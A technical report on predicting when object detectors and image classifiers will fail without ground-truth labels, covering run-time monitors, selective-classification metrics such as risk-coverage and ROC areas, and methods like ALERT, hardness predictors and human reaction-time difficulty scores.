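# Predicting When a Vision System Will Fail, Without Ground-Truth Labels

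## Detectors, their errors, and what can be known without labels

An object detector is a program that takes an image, usually one frame from a camera, and returns a list of boxes around the objects it finds. Each box has a class label, such as "car" or "pedestrian", and a confidence score between 0 and 1 that should be higher for detections that are more likely to be right. Driverless cars, farm robots and experimental landing systems for aircraft rely on detectors. Almost all of today's detectors are neural networks, which engineers train on images where people have drawn the correct boxes, called the ground truth, by hand.

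Once a detector is in service, nobody draws the correct boxes for the images it processes, so its errors go uncounted. Researchers have tried to address this with failure predictors, which are separate models or rules that estimate how likely a detector is to be wrong on an image, in a stretch of video or at a place. The base system is the system whose failures a predictor estimates, and in this report it is nearly always a detector.

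### Counting errors in a street scene

Detectors rarely place a box exactly where a person would, so counting errors requires a rule for when a box is close enough. The usual rule uses intersection over union, which is the area where the reported box and the ground-truth box overlap, divided by the total area they cover. If a pedestrian's true box is 100 pixels wide and 200 tall, and the detector reports a box of the same size 20 pixels too far to the right, the boxes overlap by 16,000 pixels and together cover 24,000. Their intersection over union is about 0.67.

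Whether 0.67 is good enough depends on the threshold. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, give 0.5 as the value in most applications, but they chose 0.7 for their own detector, which finds runways for landing aircraft. The pedestrian box is correct at 0.5, but at 0.7 it counts as two errors, a reported object that matches nothing real and a real object that no box matches.

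Now imagine a street with ten objects, six cars and four pedestrians, and a detector that reports eight boxes.

| Reported class | Confidence score | What is really there | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| car | 0.95 | car | true positive |
| car | 0.90 | car | true positive |
| pedestrian | 0.88 | pedestrian | true positive |
| car | 0.85 | car | true positive |
| car | 0.80 | car | true positive |
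| pedestrian | 0.70 | mailbox | false detection |
| pedestrian | 0.60 | pedestrian | true positive |
| car | 0.55 | reflection in a shop window | false detection |

Six boxes are true positives and two are false detections (false positives). Two cars and two pedestrians are missed objects (false negatives). They have no row in the table because the detector produced no boxes for them.

Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, here 6 out of 8, or 0.75. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector found, 6 out of 10, or 0.60. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to 0.67.

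All of this depends on the confidence threshold, the score below which the system discards a box. Raising it to 0.75 leaves five boxes, all correct. Precision rises to 1.0 and recall falls to 0.50. F1 is still 0.67, even though the system no longer reports a real pedestrian that it reported before.

Mean average precision does not require choosing a single threshold. For each class, the evaluator goes through the detections from the highest confidence score to the lowest and records the precision at each level of recall, using zero for levels the detector never reaches. The average of these values is the class's average precision. In the street scene, the top-scoring pedestrian box gives a precision of 1 over the first quarter of the recall range. The lowest-scoring one gives a precision of two thirds over the second quarter, and the remaining half counts as zero, so the average precision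 is 0.42. For cars it is 0.67, so the mean over the two classes is 0.54.

Researchers compute this over thousands of images. The evaluation code for COCO, a standard benchmark of everyday photographs, samples precision at 101 levels of recall and uses ten overlap thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. A published COCO mean average precision therefore averages results from lenient and strict requirements for where a box should be.

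### What disappears at deployment

Every number above requires ground truth. After deployment, the operator of the street detector has only the left half of the table, which lists the classes and scores. The right half came from a person who looked at the scene, and calculating recall also requires a count of the objects the detector missed.

The survey *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) defines run-time monitoring as checking a robot's performance in the phase when no ground truth exists. *Failing to Learn* (Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) aimed to analyse detector errors without human labelling. Earlier analyses had depended on datasets that people labelled at length.

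A good test score only partly makes up for this. Developers normally split one collection of images into training and test sets, so the test images resemble the training images. Rahman and colleagues regard this as the core of the problem, because a robot may work in conditions that appear in neither set. Such a difference between the training data and the data a system meets in use is called distribution shift.

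Even without shift, a test score is an average. On 2,212 synthetic runway images, Dario and colleagues' detector had a precision of 0.869 and a recall of 0.781, and it made at least one error on about 20% of the images. (With one runway per image, that recall implies errors on nearly 22%, so the figures probably come from slightly different settings.) An operator can use these results to estimate that the detector will make errors on roughly one image in five, but not to identify which images.

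### Four sources of evidence

Rahman and colleagues sort the methods by how they work. Some learn from past successes and failures, or from earlier visits to the same place. Others look for inconsistencies, for instance between successive frames or between two sensors. A third group estimates the base system's confidence or uncertainty. Their survey also sorts the same papers by whether they monitor the input, the network's internal activations, or the output.

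Anyone building a predictor most needs to know what evidence it requires and whether that evidence is available before the detector runs. These two criteria distinguish four sources of evidence.

A predictor can use the input image alone, without running the detector. Dario and colleagues built a very simple one that measures an image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edges. If any of the four values lies in the extreme tails of its distribution in the training images, the system rejects the image before the detector processes it, which also saves computation.

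Methods that use recent video differ in whether they need the vision system's output first. According to Rahman and colleagues, Daftry and colleagues (2016) used the camera image and its optical flow (the apparent motion of pixels between frames) to predict when a small drone would fail to navigate, without needing the navigation system's output first. Ramanagopal and colleagues link a detector's boxes into tracks over time and treat a gap in a track as a possible missed object, so their method needs detections from the surrounding frames.

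A robot that travels the same route every day can keep a running estimate of how often its detector has been right at each location. The detector must have run there on earlier visits, but it need not have run on the current image. In their survey, Rahman and colleagues describe how Gurău and colleagues (2018) used such estimates for a pedestrian detector to grant or deny a robot autonomy. The survey sorts methods by pipeline stage, and no stage fits this one well. It lists the method under input validation, which is a little misleading because much of the evidence comes from earlier visits.

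Some predictors use the detector's own outputs or internal features, so the detector has to run at least as far as the layer the predictor uses. Output methods may use the size, position and score of each box. Internal methods use the numbers the network computes on the way to its answer. *LFA* (2026), a recent internal method, adapts a detector to driving images and then freezes it. It runs the frozen detector on labelled images held back from the detector's training, marks the frames that contain errors, judged by missed objects, and trains a second model to predict those marks from the detector's features.

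The European aviation regulator, EASA, distinguishes three targets for monitoring: the input, the output and the system's internal representation of the situation. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) argues for monitoring the internal representation, because an image can look valid and the output can be numerically confident while the internal features that should support the prediction are absent. Checking only the image or the confidence score would not reveal that these features are missing.

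Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025), in *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*, update the classification. They keep the division into inputs, internal representations and outputs but cover only monitors that leave the network unmodified. They also say they exclude monitors that need training-time data, but this exclusion is hard to maintain because at least two of the methods they describe compare a network's activations with those recorded during training.

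The survey's conclusion that no single monitor covers every risk is hard to dispute. Of the sixteen methods in its table, one targets missed objects, and thirteen of the others look for unfamiliar inputs or deliberate attacks. This suggests that research on monitoring detectors has focused mostly on recognising such inputs, a problem related to finding missed objects but distinct from it.

### Two meanings of "independent of the algorithm"

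Authors often advertise a failure predictor as independent of the system it monitors. The phrase covers two quite different claims.

*Predicting Failures of Vision Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2014) describes ALERT, a predictor that needs only the image at the time of use. Each of its training examples pairs an image with the base system's measured accuracy on that image, so ALERT learns the failures of one particular system. The same method can be used for any vision system, but engineers who replace the detector should measure the new one's errors and train the predictor again.

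A difficulty score can also be independent in a stronger sense, if it doesn't use any vision system's errors. Ionescu, Alexe and colleagues (2017), in *How hard can it be?*, built such a score from human reaction times. Crowd workers read a question, such as whether the next image contained a dog, then looked at the image and clicked as soon as they had decided. The team asked two questions about each of 11,540 photographs, and three people answered each question, which produced 69,240 timed answers. After removing outliers and adjusting for each worker's usual speed, they averaged the times into one score per image.

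A model then learned to predict that score from the image, and it put about 75% of image pairs in the right order. The average person agrees with the group on about 80%. The model uses features from a neural network that other researchers had trained to classify images, but the method uses no record of where a vision system went wrong.

A predictor like ALERT can learn the quirks of one detector, but it becomes outdated when that detector changes. A score based on human reaction times does not become outdated in this way, but it is not derived from any detector's errors, so whoever uses it has to check that it predicts them. This check matters because, as Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) note in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, images that people find difficult are not necessarily difficult for a network.

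Rahman and colleagues make a related distinction between explicit monitoring, which uses examples of success and failure collected before deployment, and implicit monitoring, which does not. They classify 15 of 35 entries as explicit. These methods still require labeled images, but fewer of them, and the labeling happens before deployment.

### Hard inputs and unfamiliar inputs

A pedestrian half behind a parked van at dusk is hard to detect because the image holds little information, even though any large set of driving images contains plenty of similar cases. An unfamiliar input differs from the training data, but it may be clear. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, classify the ways an input can differ. The object may belong to a category the system has no label for, such as a dog in front of a car whose training classes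 did not include dogs. Fog or a faulty sensor may change how everything looks. Or a known category may appear in a new form, such as an overturned truck, or people in winter coats when all the training images date from summer.

Zhang and colleagues say that their work concerns "familiar but difficult instances". Much of the later literature on monitoring instead tried to recognise unfamiliar inputs, assuming that a network does well on inputs that resemble its training data and badly on all others.

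Guérin and colleagues dispute that assumption. They define the scope of a model f as the set of inputs on which it is right, D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}, where Ω(x) is the correct answer for x. This differs from the set of familiar inputs, since a model can be right on unfamiliar images and wrong on familiar ones. The scope also depends on the model, so a second network for the same task will probably have a different one.

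Familiarity is also vague. An image classifier in their paper was right on 93.7% of a set of small photographs. When they brightened the images step by step, its accuracy fell to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. Nobody can say at which step the photographs became unfamiliar, even with labels that show which answers were wrong.

In the runway experiment, Dario and colleagues added random noise to their test images. At the mildest noise level, the predictor that checks brightness, saturation, entropy and edges correctly identified the images as unusual and rejected practically every one, even though the detector was still right on 68% of them.

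On the original images, the same predictor caught only a fifth of the errors and rejected 15% of all images even though the detector had got them right. A predictor that used the detector's internal features caught about as many errors and wrongly rejected only 6.6% of all images. The advantage disappeared under noise. At the middle noise level, the detector failed on 60% of the images, and the internal-feature predictor flagged only about one in sixteen of those failures.

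The team combined both with a check on the aircraft's position and attitude. This caught roughly half of the errors on the original images but also needlessly rejected 31% of all images. The detector was small, the images were synthetic and the predictors were deliberately simple, so better designs may well improve on these figures. Dario and colleagues judge that the combination makes the landing system unavailable too often for safety-critical use.

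## How a failure predictor is scored

A failure predictor gives each image a score, and the operator chooses the score below which the system stops trusting its detector. A stricter threshold catches more errors but rejects more good images, a trade-off that Dario and colleagues faced when they combined their runway monitors. Comparing two predictors at one threshold each can therefore mislead, so researchers vary the threshold and measure the whole trade-off on labelled images before deployment.

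### Accuracy against coverage

In 2014 Zhang and colleagues promoted a curve that shows this trade-off. The evaluator runs the base system on a labelled test set and records its accuracy on each image, then uses the failure predictor's scores to rank the images from most to least reliable. The evaluator measures the base system's accuracy on only the top tenth of the images, for example, then on the top fifth, and so on up to the full set. The share of images included is the coverage.

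Zhang and colleagues called this share the "declaration rate" but defined it backwards, as the proportion of images on which the system gives no decision. Their procedure keeps that proportion of images and discards the rest. Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016), in *Introspective Perception*, reused the curve for a drone's depth estimates, renamed the axis "failure rate" and repeated the mistake. In both papers, a value of 1 means that the system answers every time.

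The result is easier to interpret alongside two reference curves, one for a random order and one for a perfect order. Suppose the base system is right on 65 of 100 images. With a random order, accuracy stays at about 65% at every coverage. A perfect order puts the 65 correct images first, so accuracy is 100% up to a coverage of 0.65 and then equals 0.65 divided by the coverage, or 76% at a coverage of 0.85. Real predictors usually fall between these two curves.

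The perfect curve also shows which targets no confidence score can meet. *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to check this before comparing scores. Eight small language models ranked the correct diagnosis first in at most 4.6% of ultra-rare disease cases, so even a perfect ordering could not give more than 46% accuracy on the top-ranked tenth of cases. An operator who wants 95% accuracy at a coverage of 0.85 needs a detector that is right on at least 81% of images. If it is right on only 65%, the operator has to improve the detector or relax the target.

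Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, study the gap between the real curve and the perfect one. Part of the gap comes from inherently ambiguous images, and a better predictor cannot remove that part. They also find that the usual ways of recalibrating confidence scores do little to close the gap. These methods change the scores but mostly leave the images in the same order, and the curve depends only on that order.

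### Putting a price on errors

An operator still has to choose a coverage from the curve. Zhang and colleagues proposed a risk-averse metric for this, which gives +1 point for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer. Every output therefore has to count as correct or wrong. For systems that produced graded results, such as the share of pixels labelled correctly, they set the cut-off at a level that 65% of images reached. Scoring a detector requires a similar choice, such as counting an image as correct only if the detector missed nothing in it.

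Let p be the chance that an answer is right and C the cost of an error. Answering earns p − C(1 − p) points on average, and staying silent earns nothing. Answering therefore pays only if p(1 + C) > C, or

p > C / (1 + C).

At C = 0.5, the system should answer whenever its chance of being right is above one in three, and at C = 9, whenever that chance is above 90%.

If a system is right on 65 of 100 images, answering every time scores 65 − 35 × 0.5 = 47.5 points. Suppose a failure predictor withholds 15 answers, 13 of them wrong. The system then gives 63 correct answers and 22 wrong ones, and scores 63 − 11 = 52. The score rises because only 2 of the 15 withheld answers, or 13%, were correct, well below the break-even share of a third. Withholding 15 answers at random would have lowered the expected score to about 40.

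The value of the predictor depends on C. In this example, withholding those 15 images is better than always answering if C is above 0.15, and better than never answering if C is below 2.86. Zhang and colleagues report such ranges for their predictor, ALERT, in six applications. The widest runs from 0.14 to 9 and the narrowest from 0.41 to 0.67.

The ranges are oddly narrow, with three of the six ending below C = 1.86. When the system is correct on 65% of images, always answering and never answering both score zero at that value, so any ordering better than chance should help there. The ranges may be narrow because Zhang and colleagues chose the coverage by cross-validation, which may have given poor choices on small datasets.

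The break-even rule also requires scores that are accurate probabilities. A predictor can rank images well even when its scores are far too high or too low, so *ShiftGuard* (2026), which evaluates confidence scores for image classifiers, measures ranking and probability accuracy separately. If the scores aren't reliable probabilities, the engineer can instead pick the threshold that earns the most points on labelled images.

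### Single-number summaries

Predictors are easier to compare when each has a single number, most commonly the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. At each threshold, this curve plots the share of failures the predictor flags against the share of correct outputs it flags. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen failure has a lower reliability score than a randomly chosen correct output, with ties counting as half. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.

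An alternative is the area under the risk-coverage curve, where risk is the error rate on the images kept. For N test images the area is (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / N, where R_k is the error rate among the k images with the highest reliability scores. A lower area is better. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) points out that with a random ordering, the risk equals the base system's overall error rate at every coverage. An area of 0.10 is therefore no better than chance for a detector that fails on 10% of images, but close to the best possible value, 0.07, for one that fails on 35%.

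In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) argue against relying on the ROC area alone. Some methods for estimating confidence change the classifier itself, for example by training it with a different loss function, so each is scored on a different set of failures. A method that makes the classifier worse may raise its ROC area by adding errors that are easy to spot. Jaeger and colleagues recommend the risk-coverage area as the main score because it also reflects the classifier's accuracy. When they compared methods from several research fields this way, a simple baseline, the classifier's own highest class probability, performed best overall.

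Two years later a group that included Jaeger criticised the measure he had recommended. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, showed that it gives too much weight to errors with high confidence. Five images, three right and two wrong, are enough to see the effect:

| Predictor | Order of the images, most reliable first | ROC area | Risk-coverage area | Generalized area |
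|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right, wrong, right, right, wrong | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| B | right, right, wrong, wrong, right | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

Both predictors rank a failure above a success in two of the six pairs, so their ROC areas are equal. A has the worse risk-coverage area because one of the first two images it keeps is a failure, and that failure continues to raise the error rate while few images are kept.

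The last column is the measure that Traub and colleagues proposed instead, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve. It divides the number of accepted errors by all the images rather than by those kept, and averages the result over coverage. If a is the base system's accuracy, then

generalized area = (1 − ROC area) × a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)².

Replacing the old measure with this one changed the top three of the thirteen methods on five of six datasets. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the old measure ranked one method above another that had higher accuracy and a better ordering. The second method ranked lower because of a few confident errors on photographs that were ambiguous or mislabeled.

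The change matters little for most of the predictors in this report. If engineers attach several predictors to the same unmodified detector, *a* is the same for all of them, and the formula ranks them exactly as the ROC area does. The generalized area adds information only when the base system also changes.

The older measure is still in use. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024) cite the criticism but keep the measure in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, rewriting it as a weighted error rate. An error whose confidence exceeds that of a share G of all inputs has the weight −ln(1 − G), so an error at the 99th percentile of confidence counts almost seven times as much as one at the median, compared with about twice as much in the generalized area.

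Weighting confident errors heavily suits an operator who will act only on the most reliable outputs. But averaging over all coverages includes settings that nobody would use, such as relying on a car's detector for only one frame in ten. If the operator knows roughly what coverage the application needs, the error rate at that coverage is more useful than any area under a curve. *ShiftGuard* reports this error rate at 50%, 70%, 80% and 90% coverage.

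None of these areas reflects how serious an error is. *UtilityBench* (2026), a paper on language models, proves that two systems can have the same error rate at every coverage even when one makes more serious errors. The argument applies to any measure that uses only the sequence of right and wrong answers. For a street detector, such a measure would count a missed pedestrian the same as a badly placed box around a parked car.

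Comparing predictors also takes many labels. Two candidates that use the same classifier have equal accuracy, which is known without labels, but finding out which one's confidence scores give the better order takes a lot of labelling. Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, calculated how many labels settle the choice under the generalized area. With pretrained image classifiers, finding the exact winner took 68–91% of a pool of 10,000 labels, and finding a near-winner took 50–67%.

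### When failures are rare

Another weakness of the ROC area is that it doesn't account for how rare failures are, which matters more as detectors improve. Suppose a detector fails on 50 of 1,000 frames, and a yes-or-no alarm catches 80% of the failures and wrongly flags 10% of the 950 good frames. The alarm's ROC area is 0.85, but it raises 40 true alarms and 95 false ones, so about seven in ten of its alarms are false.

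If the detector improves until it fails on only 5 frames in 1,000, the same alarm produces 4 true alarms and about 100 false ones. The ROC area is still 0.85, because it depends on the alarm rates within the failed and successful frames, not on how many frames are in each group.

With 50 failures, whether the alarm is worth using depends on how heavily errors are penalized. Withholding the 135 flagged frames leaves 865, of which 10 are failures, so the error rate falls from 5% to 1.2%. But under the risk-averse metric with C = 0.5, the score drops from 925 points to 850, because 70% of the flagged frames were fine, and withholding frames raises the score only when less than a third of them are fine. With these frames, the alarm improves the score only if the penalty for an error is more than about 2.4 times the reward for a correct answer. A missed pedestrian surely warrants a penalty that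 large, although the metric leaves out any further harm from a false alarm, such as the delay when a robot stops and waits for a person.

A report on a failure predictor should give the number of failures in the test set and the share of alarms that were correct, along with any area under the curve.

### Neighbouring video frames

All of these numbers are valid only if the test images are new to the predictor. That is easy to get wrong with video, because successive frames are nearly identical. At 20 frames per second, they are only 50 milliseconds apart. If the detector misses a cyclist in one frame, it will probably miss the same cyclist in the next.

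If an engineer assigns frames to training and test sets at random, most test frames will have a near-copy in the training set, with the same cyclist and the same verdict. A predictor can then score well by memorising scenes, so its score is a poor guide to how it would do on a new street.

Daftry and colleagues avoided this with their forest flights. They had 60,000 images, used 50,000 for training and 10,000 for validation, and kept contiguous sequences together. They acknowledged that random sampling would have made the training images more representative of the test images, but considered their own split more realistic for a robot. Two sequences from the same patch of forest could still end up on opposite sides of such a split, so holding out whole flights or whole locations is a stricter test. (A predictor that relies on earlier visits to a place is an exception. There the fair split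 is by date, with later visits held out.)

Zhang and colleagues averaged their results over ten random splits, and one of their datasets consisted of images a robot had collected. If many of those images came from the same few runs, the result on that dataset may be too favourable.

Even with a clean split, neighbouring frames make a test set look larger than it is, because many of them can show the same failure. At 20 frames per second, a detector that misses one cyclist for two and a half seconds produces 50 failed frames. An alarm that flags 40 of those frames has caught one event, so its 80% catch rate is a poor guide to how it will do on the next event.

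## Estimating difficulty from a single image

In 2014, Zhang and colleagues published ALERT, a predictor that uses only the input image, and tried to show that one simple method works for very different vision systems.

### How ALERT works

An engineer first runs the base system on labelled images and records how well it did on each one. The engineer marks a yes-or-no answer as right or wrong, and may score a system that labels every pixel by the share of pixels it labelled correctly.

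The next step is to describe each image by 14 generic features, which summarise its colours, textures, edge directions, straight lines and overall layout, among other things. ALERT then learns to predict the recorded performance from these features. For right-or-wrong records, ALERT is a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of examples by the widest possible margin, and for numerical records it is a support vector regressor, the version that predicts a number.

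Zhang and colleagues tried this on three kinds of task. The first was segmentation, where a system labels every pixel, using images from a ground robot and photographs from PASCAL VOC, a benchmark with 20 object classes. The second was estimating vanishing points, where parallel lines in a room appear to meet, and using them to estimate the camera's focal length and rotation. The third was predicting how memorable a photograph is. In a separate experiment, ALERT predicted the errors of classifiers for visual attributes, such as whether a person is wearing sunglasses.

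The tasks did not include object detection. The closest was segmentation, but a pedestrian who covers 1% of a street image changes the share of correct pixels by at most one percentage point. (The team also tried averaging the share over classes, which gives small classes more weight.) To warn of missed objects, ALERT would need to predict something else, such as the share of objects the detector found in each image.

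### ALERT and the system's own confidence

ALERT ranked images better than chance in all these tasks. The robot images it rated least reliable had strong shadows or bad exposure. It gave high ratings to PASCAL photographs of isolated objects and low ratings to those of crowded scenes with many small regions.

Zhang and colleagues also compared ALERT with the base system's own confidence, where the system had one. For the robot's segmentation system, this was the average uncertainty of its pixel labels. For vanishing points, it was the share of detected lines that fitted none of the estimated points. The system's own confidence often did better than ALERT, but adding the two scores together did better than either, so the generic features added some information. An operator who can run the base system on every image therefore has little reason to use ALERT alone.

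The attribute experiment was an exception, where ALERT beat the classifiers' confidence on most of the four datasets. But ALERT used the attribute classifiers' outputs instead of the 14 features, so the base system had to run first. It also learned from object categories that the classifiers had not seen in training. This gave it examples of how they fail on new categories, which their confidence scores did not reflect.

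Zhang and colleagues then used those warnings to recognise new kinds of object from lists of attributes (a zebra is striped and has four legs). For each image they ignored the attributes that ALERT flagged, on average 12 of 85 in the animal dataset. This improved accuracy on all four datasets, and by more than ignoring the same number of attributes predicted with the least confidence.

On the risk-averse metric, where an error loses half a point, ALERT reportedly earned up to seven times as many points as always answering. This result is harder to accept, because Zhang and colleagues say they counted 65% of images as correct. At that rate, always answering earns 0.475 points per image, and even a perfect predictor earns only 0.65, 1.4 times as much.

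A sevenfold gain is possible only if the system is right on roughly 33% to 37% of images. A share of 35% would also make sense of the puzzlingly narrow ranges of error penalties in the same paper. At that share, always answering and never answering score the same when the penalty is 0.54. Any useful predictor should help at that penalty, and all six ranges include it. The paper most likely has the shares of correct and incorrect images swapped. If so, the multiple is large mainly because always answering scored only about 0.025 points per image.

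### Why not fix the detector instead?

Zhang and colleagues themselves raise the objection that if a model can learn when a vision system will fail, perhaps its developers should have trained the system to avoid those failures. For a formal version of this objection, they cite a 2009 paper by Phillips and Beveridge on "biometric-completeness", subtitled "the equivalence of matching and quality". In biometrics, a matcher decides whether two samples, such as two fingerprints, come from the same person, and a quality score estimates whether a sample is good enough for the matcher to work.

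Predicting a matcher's failures and matching itself might be equivalent problems. If a second model could identify every wrong decision a matcher made on a yes-or-no task, reversing those decisions would produce a perfect matcher. A perfect failure predictor must therefore be at least as hard to build as a perfect matcher.

Real failure predictors are much weaker. If 40% of the flagged decisions are wrong, against 5% of the rest, the flag is useful to an operator, but reversing the flagged decisions would make the matcher worse. The objection applies fully only when more than half of the flagged decisions are wrong.

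Zhang and colleagues give several reasons for using a separate failure predictor. Some vision systems, including their vanishing-point estimator, do not learn from data. When there are many possible outputs, knowing that one is wrong does little to identify the right one. A failure predictor can also use features that are hard to build into the base system, such as the layout of the whole image when the base system classifies small patches. Training also rewards correct labels without requiring the confidence score to match the chance of error.

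Some of these replies are less convincing now that detectors learn their own features from the image, because they can in principle learn whatever a summary of its colours or layout would contain. ALERT's results suggest that it helps less when a system already uses similar information. Its benefit was smaller for the memorability system, which already used many of the same features, than for the other systems.

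The reply about large outputs still holds. In object detection, for example, a warning that a street image contains a missed object doesn't locate or identify the object. The reply about confidence also holds, especially for missed objects, because the detector outputs no box for them that could have a low score.

A predictable failure may also persist after training because the image lacks detail. If a camera records a pedestrian at dusk as a few dark pixels, a model can learn that detectors often fail on such images, but training cannot recover the missing detail.

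The objection is strongest about data, because ALERT needs labelled images on which the base system makes mistakes, and a developer could add those images to the detector's training set instead. A fair test would use the same labelled images both ways and compare the results. But a failure predictor is the practical choice for an operator who bought a finished detector and cannot retrain it.

### Describing failures in words

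In *Towards Transparent Systems* (2014), Bansal, Farhadi and Parikh ran part of that test while building a failure predictor that people could read. They used two image classifiers, one for 60 celebrities and one for 37 animal species, and described every image by attributes such as "has bangs" or "lives in forest".

Bansal and colleagues divide the images that the classifier got wrong into clusters. For each cluster, they fit a model that separates its images from the correctly classified ones using only a few attributes. They then move each misclassified image to the cluster whose model gives it the highest score, and repeat both steps until the clusters stop changing. The attributes that remain in each model describe its cluster, for example "not male, blonde hair, pointy nose, high cheekbones". They call the full set of descriptions a specification sheet.

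The sheets predicted failures better than chance for a reader who judges every attribute correctly. The area under the precision-recall curve for these warnings was 0.55 for celebrities, compared with 0.45 for random guesses, and 0.71 for animals, compared with 0.61.

An automatic version estimated the attributes itself and also used the classifier's confidence. It scored 0.68 on celebrities, compared with 0.64 for confidence alone, but both scored 0.77 on animals. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a significant improvement over confidence, which somewhat overstates the result given the tie on animals.

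The descriptions are more useful to people than a single difficulty score. A developer who reads that a detector misses pedestrians in dark clothes at night knows which images to collect. Untrained crowd workers correctly judged whether an image matched a description 85% of the time for faces and 74% for animals, where guessing would give 50%. However, the method can only describe kinds of failure that occur in the labelled images, and someone has to choose and annotate the attributes.

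To address the objection about data, Bansal and colleagues retrained the classifiers with the additional images they used to build the sheets. The classifiers' confidence was then slightly worse at predicting failures, which supports the view that more training does not fix overconfidence. However, the comparison does not show how many errors the additional training removed. The celebrity classifier had learned from only ten images per person and was right 55% of the time, so more images may well have made it more accurate.

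### Training a hardness predictor with the classifier

*Anatomy of a failure* (2026) scores how hard an image is for a classifier by averaging seven existing measures of difficulty. These include how quickly the network learned the image during training, how often the network later forgot it, and how far the image's features lie from those of typical examples. Most of the seven require the correct label, so they are better suited to studying labelled datasets than to monitoring a system in use. Estimating the difficulty of new images requires a model trained to predict it.

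Wang and Vasconcelos (2018), in *Towards Realistic Predictors*, trained such a model together with the classifier it monitors, updating the two networks in turn. ALERT, in contrast, is applied to a finished system. Let p be the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class of a training image, and let s be the hardness, between 0 and 1, that the monitoring network predicts for that image.

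While the hardness network stays fixed, the classifier learns by minimising −s log p summed over the images, so hard images count more. Then the classifier stays fixed and the hardness network minimises

−[p log(1 − s) + (1 − p) log s],

which is lowest at s = 1 − p. If the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, for example, the target hardness is 0.1. In use, the hardness network needs neither a label nor the classifier's output, and the system rejects any image whose predicted hardness is above a threshold.

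Wang and Vasconcelos tested this only on image classification. The table gives accuracy on accepted images from MIT67, a dataset of 67 kinds of indoor scene. Both columns use the same classifier, which the team fine-tuned on the easier training images.

| Target share rejected | Accuracy when rejecting by confidence | Accuracy when rejecting by predicted hardness |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 73.4% | 75.4% |
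| 10% | 75.8% | 76.6% |
| 15% | 77.2% | 77.9% |
| 20% | 81.3% | 81.1% |
| 25% | 83.1% | 82.9% |

Predicted hardness has a clear advantage when the system rejects few images, but none when it rejects 20%. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the advantage was 0.7 points at 5% and no more than 0.1 from 10% onwards. Even the gain at 5% is uncertain, because Wang and Vasconcelos set each threshold to reject a given share of the training images, so the two methods may have rejected different shares of the test images. If the hardness network rejected more, that alone would raise its accuracy on the rest.

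The classifier was most accurate when it and the hardness predictor had the same architecture but separate weights. When the two networks shared their early layers, the classifier's accuracy on MIT67 fell from 72.3% to 67.6%. Wang and Vasconcelos conclude that classifying images and predicting their hardness are fundamentally different tasks, and that a network's own features are a poor basis for predicting its failures.

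This claim goes further than the evidence. The classifier's accuracy fell because training for two goals changed the layers it relied on. A method such as *LFA*, which freezes the detector before training a second model on its features, cannot harm the detector in this way. Still, the gains at low rejection rates are some evidence that a second network, given the same image and no additional labels, can learn to predict some of the errors made by a network trained end to end.

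### Difficulty measured by people

Ionescu and colleagues used Kendall's tau to measure how well difficulty scores matched the human reaction times they had collected. Tau is the number of image pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

On this scale, the average person's agreement with the group was 0.56 and the best model's was 0.47. Simple measurements of the image did much worse. File size reached 0.11, the total strength of edges 0.24, the number of regions of uniform colour and texture 0.27, and a combination of such measurements 0.30. The model still reached 0.43 when trained on ten object classes and tested on ten others, so it had not merely learned which classes are hard.

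People took longer on images that contained more objects (0.32) or more classes of object (0.33), and on images whose objects were small or far from the centre. These properties probably make detection harder too, if only because a detector has more chances to miss an object when there are more of them. But the human task was easier than detection in one important way, because a person asked whether an image contains a dog can stop at the first one, while a detector has to find every dog.

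Ionescu and colleagues compared human difficulty with an image classifier's performance only by class. The six classes that took people longest (sofas, bottles, television monitors, dining tables, chairs and potted plants) were also the six on which the classifier had its lowest average precision. Agreement was weak among the other fourteen classes, where the class that took people longer had the lower precision in 56 of 91 pairs (62%), compared with the half expected by chance. Trains and people, for example, were of middling difficulty for the crowd workers but among the classifier's best classes. Human times therefore separated cluttered indoor objects from the rest but were much less useful for finer distinctions.

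Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023), in *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, measured how long people need to see an object to recognize it, rather than how long they take to respond. They used 4,771 photographs of household objects, half from ImageNet and half from ObjectNet, a test set of photographs that people took in their own homes. Each photograph appeared for between 17 milliseconds and 10 seconds, followed by a scrambled pattern that interrupted visual processing. The viewer then chose the object from a list of 50. Seven people saw each photograph at each of six durations. A photograph's minimum viewing time is the shortest duration at which most of them chose correctly.

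Classifiers did much worse on photographs that people needed longer to recognise. ResNet-50 correctly classified 94% of the ImageNet photographs that people recognised in 17 milliseconds, but only 65% of those they needed 10 seconds to recognise. On ObjectNet, its accuracy fell from 80% to 27%. The accuracy of a version of CLIP, a larger network trained on images paired with text, fell less on ObjectNet, from 97% to 70%.

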